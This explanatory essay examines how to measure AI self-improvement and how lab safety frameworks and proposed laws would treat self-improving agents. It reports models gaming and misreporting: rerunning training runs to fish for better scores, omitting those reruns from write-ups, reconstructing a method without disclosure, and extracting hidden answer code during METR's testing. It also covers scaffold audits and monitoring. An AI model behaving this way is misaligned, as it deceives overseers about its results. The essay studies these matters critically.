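A result from OpenAI shows how easily this happens with scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out by exploring. Its official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) ("Two improvements by OpenAI raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by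 188%"), the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored 38.3% instead of 13.3% and produced a sixth as much output. This is good evidence that scaffolds matter, but it isn't evidence of self-improvement, because OpenAI made the changes and the new scaffold is for playing games, not for improving agents.

### The swap test

To find out whether an agent has become a better improver, researchers can take the old improver and the new one, give each a fresh copy of the same target, allow both the same budget, and compare the gains. In symbols, the result is

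$$\Delta = G(I_{\text{new}}, X, b) - G(I_{\text{old}}, X, b)$$

where *G* is the average rise in the score of target *X* after improver *I* has worked on it with budget *b*. If Δ is clearly above zero, the new improver is better, at least on targets like *X*.

The target has to be untouched because an already improved one may give the improver a head start or leave it less room to improve. The budget has to be equal because an improver that makes twice as many attempts will usually find more improvements. The score should come from tasks that played no part in selecting either improver, and the researchers need enough runs to tell a real difference from luck. Weco's ignition test for AIDE² met most of these conditions, but three runs per agent were too few to show which agent improved its target faster.

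The choice of target also matters. If the claim is about recursion, the target should resemble the improver, such as the scaffold of another agent, because success on ordinary programs shows only that the improver can improve ordinary programs. *Hyperagents* comes closest to this, because it freezes each meta agent and measures the gains that agent produces in new task agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a version whose editor never changed is less direct, because the two versions soon had different code to edit.

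Even a clear pass doesn't show that the old improver produced the new one, or that the next generation will be better again. The new improver would do just as well in the test if engineers had written it by hand, so a claim of self-improvement also needs a record of how it was produced. To find out whether improvement continues, researchers would have to repeat the test with a third and fourth generation on the same target and see whether the gains keep rising.

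### An invented example with two changes at once

An improver consists of a model and a scaffold, and companies often replace both together. A test that swaps the whole agent then can't show which change helped, but testing all four combinations of the old and new models and scaffolds can. In this invented example, each combination gets the same untouched target and the same budget, and raises the target's score by the following number of points.

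| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old scaffold** | 10 | 20 |
| **New scaffold** | 14 | 26 |

The new scaffold adds 4 points with the old model (14 − 10) and 6 with the new one (26 − 20). The new model adds 10 points in the old scaffold (20 − 10) and 12 in the new one (26 − 14).

The ranges exist because the two changes work better together. If their separate effects added up, the new agent would score 10 + 4 + 10 = 24 points, but it scores 26. The extra 2 points don't belong to either change alone. Splitting them evenly would credit the scaffold with 5 points and the model with 11, but an even split is a convention.

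Which difference counts as evidence depends on the unit. If the old agent wrote the new scaffold while its model stayed frozen, the 4-point difference in the first column supports the claim that the agent became a better improver. The old and new agents differ by 16 points, but crediting the new scaffold with all 16 would overstate its effect fourfold, because the new agent also has a new model. If the unit is the lab, all 16 points count, as long as the lab's earlier models helped produce both the new scaffold and the new model.

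Detecting small effects takes many runs. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.4, so the scaffold's 4-point effect is probably real. The 2-point bonus from combining the changes is calculated from all four averages, so its standard error is 2. That bonus could easily be due to chance.

Published studies rarely fill in all four cells. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed, but didn't run, an experiment that would put one frozen model in four scaffolds. It would extend only one column, and it would measure how well each scaffold solves tasks, not how well it improves other agents.

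For a model that trains on its own output, the old and new versions would each write training data for the same student. But training data can suit particular weights, which is why SEAL writes new self-edits in every round. A student might therefore learn better from data written by the model it was copied from. A careful test would use a copy of each model as a student, which again gives four cells.

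### Can a model do research without a lab around it?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents can do AI research without researchers working alongside them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had people who wrote those papers grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online, and the graders had worked on the same questions for months.

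One question concerned the personas that language models can take on and how well developers can control them. The other was how to design a detector that warns when a table of data no longer resembles the data a prediction model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use, web access, and processors for running experiments.

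The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer rewrites. The agents did better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

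The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' but dropped them after small tests on handmade or synthetic data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. An AI reviewer built into the setup found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

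Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues have released their materials for one of the papers, so other experts can check the verdict on it.

They also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This changed the model and the scaffold together, so if the second run had succeeded, the result would not have shown which change was responsible. Since both runs failed, OpenClaw alone probably didn't cause the failures, although a better scaffold might still help either model.

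*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, describes InnovationEval, a test with a measurable result. An agent has to invent a method for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. The study compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

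Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore that it made training much slower. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran almost identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their logs, possibly because their agents had to satisfy a reviewer, whereas Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score.

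Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several failed experiments. Having the right idea was not enough to implement it successfully. This is compatible with the successful engineering in the shadow evaluations, because getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a new method to work.

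Models have improved quickly since then, and Owen and Bye say recent ones do far better than those from a year earlier would have. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six of them on its own work, none met its standard for staff, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

### Why a lab can speed up with agents that fail alone

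These studies are evidence against the claim that the models tested could run AI research by themselves. A lab could still be speeding up, because its staff can supply what the agents lacked. For example, a supervisor who saw an agent abandon its best idea after five hours could tell it to go back and use a larger dataset.

In an invented example, a researcher spends ten days on a project, six on engineering and four on choosing an approach and judging the results. An agent takes over the engineering, and the researcher needs one day to check its work. Each project now takes five days of the researcher's time, so the lab can do twice as many projects, even though the agent would have failed every one of them alone.

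The gain depends heavily on how long checking takes. If the researcher needed five days to check the agent's work, the project would take nine days and nearly all the benefit would be gone. Misleading write-ups like those in Epoch AI's study matter to a lab even if its staff catch every one, because catching them takes time.

The results also count against one route to faster progress. Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts assume researchers will hand whole projects to agents and judge only the output. Their test closely matched that arrangement, and it didn't work. A lab that divides projects into well-defined pieces avoids the problem, but its staff still have to do that work.

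It is unclear how much progress at the leading labs depends on open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team behind the shadow evaluations expect agents to bring fast progress on goals that are easy to check, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to broad RSI. METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict this view. The disagreement is over whether a lab can make most of the progress needed for broad RSI by raising scores it already knows how to measure.

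### What OpenAI's RSI Index measures

OpenAI has an internal set of tests called the RSI Index. According to The Decoder, the tasks come from real AI research and include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, improving training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 41.7%.

Despite its name, the index measures a model's skill at research tasks, not a self-improvement loop. A model could score 100% and still have no effect on later models if OpenAI never used it for research. The result of one test also doesn't change the model that takes the next test.

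For a lab to have a loop, the new model has to be better at improving models than the old one was, and the old model's work has to be part of the reason. The RSI Index is useful evidence for the first condition. If OpenAI gave both models the same scaffold and budget, the comparison is close to a swap test, with the research tasks as the targets. But the index provides no evidence for the second condition, because the 16.2-point difference could have come entirely from human ideas and a larger training run.

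To connect the halves, OpenAI would have to estimate how much worse Sol would have been without GPT-5.5's help, and how much worse Sol's successor would have been without Sol's help. If Sol's help made the larger difference, with staff and computing held constant, that would be evidence that the loop is getting stronger.

OpenAI has also said that Sol helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This evidence is more practical because the work affected a real product. But Luna isn't Sol's successor, so the loop closes only if the time saved goes into building a better model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety and capabilities doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

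Research scores also need checking for cheating. When METR tested Sol on software tasks before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's measurement depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which would mean the cheating rate isn't purely a property of the weights. These tests were different from OpenAI's, and they don't show that the RSI Index is inflated.

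The OpenRSI Index, a separate project with a similar name, is still in an early preview. It gives agents open model-development projects and scores them against the human recipe they started from. One sample task needs more than 18,000 hours of processor time per run. This scale makes the index more realistic than most benchmarks, but it too measures skill, because its tests and human baseline are fixed.

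### Taking away the people, or the AIs

A more direct way to learn what people and AIs contribute to a lab is to imagine removing one of them. In an April 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra uses such removals to define the three milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy. If *P* is a lab's normal rate of progress, $P_{\text{no people}}$ its rate with only AIs, and $P_{\text{no AIs}}$ its rate with only people, the definitions are:

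- **Adequacy:** $P_{\text{no people}} > 0$
- **Parity:** $P_{\text{no people}} > P_{\text{no AIs}}$
- **Supremacy:** $P_{\text{no people}} > P$

Four invented labs show how these can come apart from the size of AI's contribution. Each normally progresses at a rate of 100.

| Lab | Rate without people | Rate without AIs | Latest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | None |
| B | 5 | 40 | Adequacy |
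| C | 45 | 30 | Parity |
| D | 110 | 10 | Supremacy |

AI doubles the pace of lab A, but the lab would stop completely without its staff. Cotra compares this to farming. If farmers had to give up their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but if the farmers left, the machines would produce nothing. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

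The two removals test different units. Removing the people shows whether the AIs are self-sufficient, and removing the AIs shows how much the lab depends on them. The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues come from small versions of the first test, and they are equally consistent with lab A and lab B. They don't estimate how much the lab depends on its AIs.

Cotra also defines "full automation of AI R&D" in these terms, as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This threshold falls between parity and supremacy, so people would still be useful to a lab that had fully automated its research.

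In April, Cotra thought AI research hadn't reached adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced everyone doing the research, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been entirely shocked to learn that AI had already passed the milestone, and she expected it to do so within a couple of years. She guessed that parity would take about two more years, and supremacy at most one year after that.

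Even a large loss from removing the AIs wouldn't prove that a lab's improvement is recursive. Farms depend on tractors, but tractors don't design better tractors. A more informative test would move staff from the newest model back to the previous one. If the lab's rate of improvement then fell from 100 to 80, the newest model would account for the missing 20. Repeating the test with each generation would show whether that contribution is growing, as it must in a strengthening loop.

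### Why nobody can run a clean removal test

No company would send its researchers home for months, or stop using its own models, while its rivals kept working. If one did, there would be no identical lab to compare it with, and a discovery or a delivery of chips might also change its progress during those months.

The result would also depend on how long the test lasted. Staff who lost their AI tools would be slow at first, but the damage would shrink as they hired more programmers and relearned old habits. Agents left without people could probably spend a while running experiments that people had already planned, and the damage would grow once those ran out. A one-week test could therefore make the AIs look self-sufficient and the people look helpless, while a one-year test could show the opposite.

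Another problem with adequacy, Cotra points out, is that a lab could pass that milestone without anyone noticing. When AIs first become barely able to do research alone, they will be much worse at it than a lab with people, so nobody will bother to hand the work over.

There are several partial substitutes. Shadow evaluations remove people from single projects, and researchers can repeat them as models improve. Other experiments do the reverse and remove AI from single tasks, but these have become harder to run. Developers are reluctant to work without AI, and METR reports that many now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time a developer takes to finish one task no longer shows how much work gets done in a day.

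Another substitute is to assess a lab's work task by task. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that contribute to AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings show where people are still needed, but their average could mislead. If 59 of 60 tasks were fully automated and the last was deciding which experiments to run, a lab without people might still make no useful progress.

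OpenAI has applied Epoch AI's categories to its own researchers' use of agents. 龙玥, in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* ("OpenAI discloses 'internal RSI progress' for the first time"), reports that agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but planning tasks, such as deciding what to do or whether to continue, made up only a small part of what the agents produced. This suggests that people still make most of those decisions, but it doesn't show that agents couldn't, because staff may prefer to make them themselves.

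According to the same report, by mid-August OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio can't replace a removal test. Without the agents, the lab might lose far more or far less than three quarters of its progress, because an hour of an agent's running time may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but OpenAI warned that it couldn't credit agents with the whole increase, because its computing power had grown a great deal too.

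A later report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts the company's evidence into inputs, process and outputs. It lists lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs, along with OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the question of whether a lab is improving itself, only the index should count as an output, because lines of code and numbers of experiments measure activity.

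The best available substitute may be an experiment inside a lab. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. A lab could, for instance, give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few months before the others, keep each team's computing budget the same, and have outside experts grade the results without knowing which teams had the model early.

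Such an experiment would measure what the newest model adds without shutting anything down. Its main weakness is that teams in a lab share code and ideas. If the teams with the new model wrote better tools and everyone used them, the difference between the two groups would shrink, and the experiment would understate the model's value to the lab.

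## Which unit do safety policies and proposed laws watch?

Any rule about self-improving AI has to name something people can check, and that choice determines which unit the rule covers. Two cases show the differences. In one, a small software company runs an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold around a frozen model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. In the other, the staff of a large AI lab use AI coding agents to build the next model, but still choose the research and approve the results. Most rules that companies and politicians have written or proposed cover only one of these cases or neither.

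### Anthropic's policy and the pace of a company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that lists the AI capabilities the company thinks call for stronger protections. One such capability is automating research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It considers this field easier to assess than the others, and fast enough progress in AI could very quickly bring on all the other dangers in the policy.

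Anthropic can cross this threshold in either of two ways. The first, replacement, requires that its models be able to do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. This tests what the models can do without the staff. The standard is demanding because a lab could speed up enormously and still need a few people to choose its experiments.

The other route is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

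- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that the company has kept up without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
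- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a lab normally triples both its computing and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, so the factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would usually less than double the pace of progress.

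The acceleration route depends on how fast a company makes progress. It covers the lab with AI coders once the lab's rate of progress doubles, even if people make every important decision. It doesn't cover the small company's agent, and wouldn't even if every AI developer adopted the same wording, because the agent could get better at rewriting itself for months without doubling anyone's overall rate of progress.

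### How Anthropic came to say it had crossed the threshold

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. It objected, among other things, that the argument missed the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before any model fully automated it. Anthropic had assessed the model's abilities but paid too little attention to what the company could do with it. In April, after readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic reworded the definition of a doubling.

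Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes since February. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had maxed out its best task-based tests. Those tests can't show whether a new model is more skilled than the last one, so the company's pace became more important as evidence.

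The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

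In Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.97 times normal would mean a yearly factor of about 76 instead of 81. No available measurement is precise enough to tell these apart. The public wording was accurate, but it emphasized which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, when it was more useful to know that the estimate was almost on it. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

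In a 26 October filing for its public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a 2 November filing, it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its estimate of a rough doubling three days later. Cotra then argued that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold, because she read METR's findings on speed and cause as meeting the policy's conditions on both. Her summary leaves out the condition about further acceleration, but METR's findings give it some support too. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

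Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared the recent pace with the trend before October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. If progress was faster than that trend for part of the period, the ratio under the policy would be lower. The condition on cause is easier to satisfy. Even on Tadepalli's figures, in which AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration and research computing for much of the rest, AI's share would still be substantial.

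On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. This was also Cotra's conclusion, but Anthropic argued for it differently, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

A good reason to let expectations count is that much of the evidence about acceleration arrives late, since a benchmark score reflects research that the lab has already finished. If Anthropic waited for a clear trend, it might take precautions too late. This risk is more than theoretical, because Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration.

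But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models, specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. The announcement is useful as a warning, but it adds little to the public evidence that Anthropic's research loop is getting stronger.

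### A company's pace and a model's label

Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before the filing. In the card, which covers the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both documents can be right, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

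But some of Anthropic's commitments depend on whether it is the model or the company that crosses the threshold. The company promises a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. That definition suits the replacement route, since a given model can be judged on whether it could replace the research staff. It suits the acceleration route less well, because several models, better scaffolds and the staff may all have contributed to a doubling of the company's pace. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it's unclear whether the promise applies to reports about those models. The gap may not matter in practice, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold separately include risk reports with outside review.

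Anthropic's other plans include ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and better internal testing for ways around its safeguards. It also intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything".

Nothing in these plans automatically slows Anthropic down. The policy commits the company to delaying development if necessary, but only if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The policy's stronger recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

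A company can also rewrite a voluntary threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects labs to do this when they cross a threshold and nothing bad seems to follow. As of 2 December, Anthropic's July version of this threshold was still in force.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is at the High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is at the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several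 months.

OpenAI assigns these levels to models, but only the superhuman agent criterion depends purely on a model's skill. The High level depends on how much a model helps the staff, and the fivefold speed-up measures the company's pace. A lab whose progress had doubled because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far below the speed at which OpenAI would call a model Critical. OpenAI's RSI Index, the internal test described earlier, can provide evidence about skill but not about pace.

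Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, has separate levels for a model's skill and for the pace of AI development. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost. The acceleration level applies if Google has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The framework doesn't specify how much faster counts as substantial, though the 1% of training time that AlphaEvolve saved presumably wouldn't qualify.

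According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

The small company's agent would reach none of these levels, because it doesn't assist researchers at OpenAI or Google, can't replace a research team, and doesn't affect the pace of a large lab. The lab with AI coders could reach OpenAI's High level fairly early, since coding agents already do much of what a research engineer does. It would reach the pace levels only when the whole company had sped up, and it might never reach the skill levels if its agents kept failing at open-ended research.

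### Checks that wait for a new model

These frameworks also have to set when a company must reassess a model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that companies mostly reassess after training events, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in computing. Companies do test their models with good scaffolds, but if an agent rewrites its scaffold between two assessments, nothing prompts the company to test it again.

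Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Both rules compare one model with another, so a much better scaffold around an old model wouldn't obviously trigger either. The new scaffold might go unexamined until the next regular report, up to six months later.

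Whether this matters depends on how much a scaffold can add to a frozen model. Under the ceiling argument, the weights eventually set a limit, but the agent's abilities could rise a long way before reaching it. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the scaffold. People made those changes, but an agent might find similar ones.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish three things that an auditor might confuse. An agent may make more attempts with the same tools, which can't take it past its present limit. It may retrain its model while in use, which an auditor would detect by comparing the weights. Or it may rewrite its tools and the way it breaks up tasks, which comparing the weights would not reveal. They recommend monitoring whether the scaffold is expanding itself.

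They don't set out a form for such an audit, but their argument suggests what it should record:

- every tool that the agent wrote and kept for later use
- every change to how it divides up tasks or chooses among results
- every change to its own tests, since an agent that edits its tests can raise its score without improving
- whether a person or the agent made the change
- the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent can solve at least once in many attempts, before and after

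The last item comes from the experiment they proposed but haven't run, so the argument for scaffold audits still rests on the hypothesis that new scaffolds can sometimes extend what a frozen model can do. If scaffolds never do this, an audit of the model alone would miss nothing.

### The objection that scaffolds change every day

Developers constantly edit prompts, tools and control code, and most of the edits are trivial. Requiring a safety assessment after every change would be unworkable and would hide the few important changes among thousands of others. In the main AIDE² run, the system rejected most of the proposed rewrites. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also admit that their check is biased towards false alarms, because a scaffold can keep growing while its benefits shrink to nothing.

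The objection is a good reason not to assess each change separately, but developers could still record the changes and test their combined effect. Software teams already keep a history of edits to their code, so recording takes little extra work. Suppose an agent changes its scaffold 20 times a day. It would make 1,800 changes over a 90-day quarter, but a weekly test on a fixed set of tasks would need only 13 runs.

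The weekly test should compare the current scaffold with the last one the company fully assessed. If it compared each week with the week before, a steady gain of one percentage point a week would look like noise every time but add up to 13 points over a quarter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's large gain came from changes that looked like routine engineering, and an auditor who judged each one separately might have dismissed them all.

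If an agent edits the code that proposes or selects its future edits, the change deserves a closer look whatever the test result, because the agent has changed its own improver. Such edits are rarer than ordinary ones and matter more for self-improvement, but they may not affect the score on ordinary tasks for some time.

Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work would capture much of the necessary data. However, the company describes searching its logs for security threats, misconduct and training that departs from its published principles for Claude, so it would have to add a search for scaffolds that make an old model more capable. A small company with its own agent has no such plan and no duty to make one, so records are least likely to exist for improvements made at the scaffold level.

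### Three proposals from outside the company frameworks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation for the leading labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One part would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The unit is the lab's chain of models, and the rule applies when one model starts work on its successor.

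The wait would lengthen the loop. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, an extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. If the full wait is added to the delay, the minimum rises to between 2.5 and 2.8 years. For a lab with a delay of one month, it would rise from about four months to between 11 and 15 months. The rule would slow the fastest loops most, which is probably what its supporters want.

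The rule would not stop a lab's staff from using older models in the meantime, or stop those models from improving their scaffolds. A lab could also try to release many slightly stronger models, none of them "much stronger" than the last. The rule would need a measure of strength that adds up small steps and counts gains from scaffolds as well as from weights. If it counted only gains from weights, the small company's agent would never have to wait, because its model never changes.

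Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants much stricter limits. In September 2026, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

The ban's scope depends mostly on what "builds" means. If it includes helping to build, the ban would cover every leading lab, because their models already write code for later models, and the small company, because its agent produces better versions of itself. If "builds" means that an AI does the whole job without people, the ban would exempt a lab that keeps a few researchers in charge, however fast it was moving. It might still cover the small company's agent, which works without supervision but poses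 much less danger. To avoid banning the less dangerous case while allowing the more dangerous one, the law would have to specify how large an improvement counts, or how much of the work people must do.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on security problems raised by new technology, is trying to draw this kind of line. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute says its wider programme protects against "models capable of RSI". These descriptions suggest two different units to watch, configurations and models. A list of dangerous models would miss an ordinary model inside a scaffold that keeps improving it, while a list of dangerous configurations could include that scaffold, as well as a lab that gives its agents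 authority over training runs.

A useful line between routine development and RSI would have to depend on whether an AI's work feeds back into the development of its successors. A coding agent that fixes bugs in a lab's website is doing routine development, but the same agent becomes part of a loop when it works on the code that trains its successor, even if the tasks look identical to the programmer who assigns them. This line would be hard to enforce because an inspector would need to know what the agent's work is used for as well as what the agent does.

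The table shows how the main rules would treat the two cases, assuming that they applied to every company.

| Rule | What people would check | Small company's agent rewriting its scaffold | Lab using AI coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acceleration route | The company's rate of progress | Outside | Inside once progress doubles, mainly or partly because of AI |
| OpenAI's Critical level | A model's research skill, or a fivefold speed-up | Outside | Outside until its models are superhuman researchers or its pace rises fivefold |
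| Google DeepMind's automation level | A model's ability to replace a research team | Outside | Outside while people are still needed |
| Scaffold audit | Changes to the agent's tools and code | Inside | Inside only where agents rewrite their own scaffolds |
| Amodei's waiting period | The first use of a much stronger model to build another | Outside while the model stays the same | Inside at each large step |
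| Casar's ban, read broadly | Any AI that helps build better AI | Inside | Inside |
| Casar's ban, read narrowly | AI that builds better AI without people | Probably inside | Outside |

Improvement that spreads between companies is hard to catch with a threshold applied to one company at a time. Suppose AI speeds up progress at each of four labs by a factor of 1.6, partly because they learn from one another's discoveries. None has doubled its pace, so none crosses a threshold like Anthropic's, although the whole field has accelerated. A regulator would need comparable figures from every lab to notice. Anthropic has proposed three measurements that labs could report: the share of their AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own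 risk assessment teams. If other labs did the same, evaluators could compare the labs, but would also need to record which discoveries each lab took from elsewhere.
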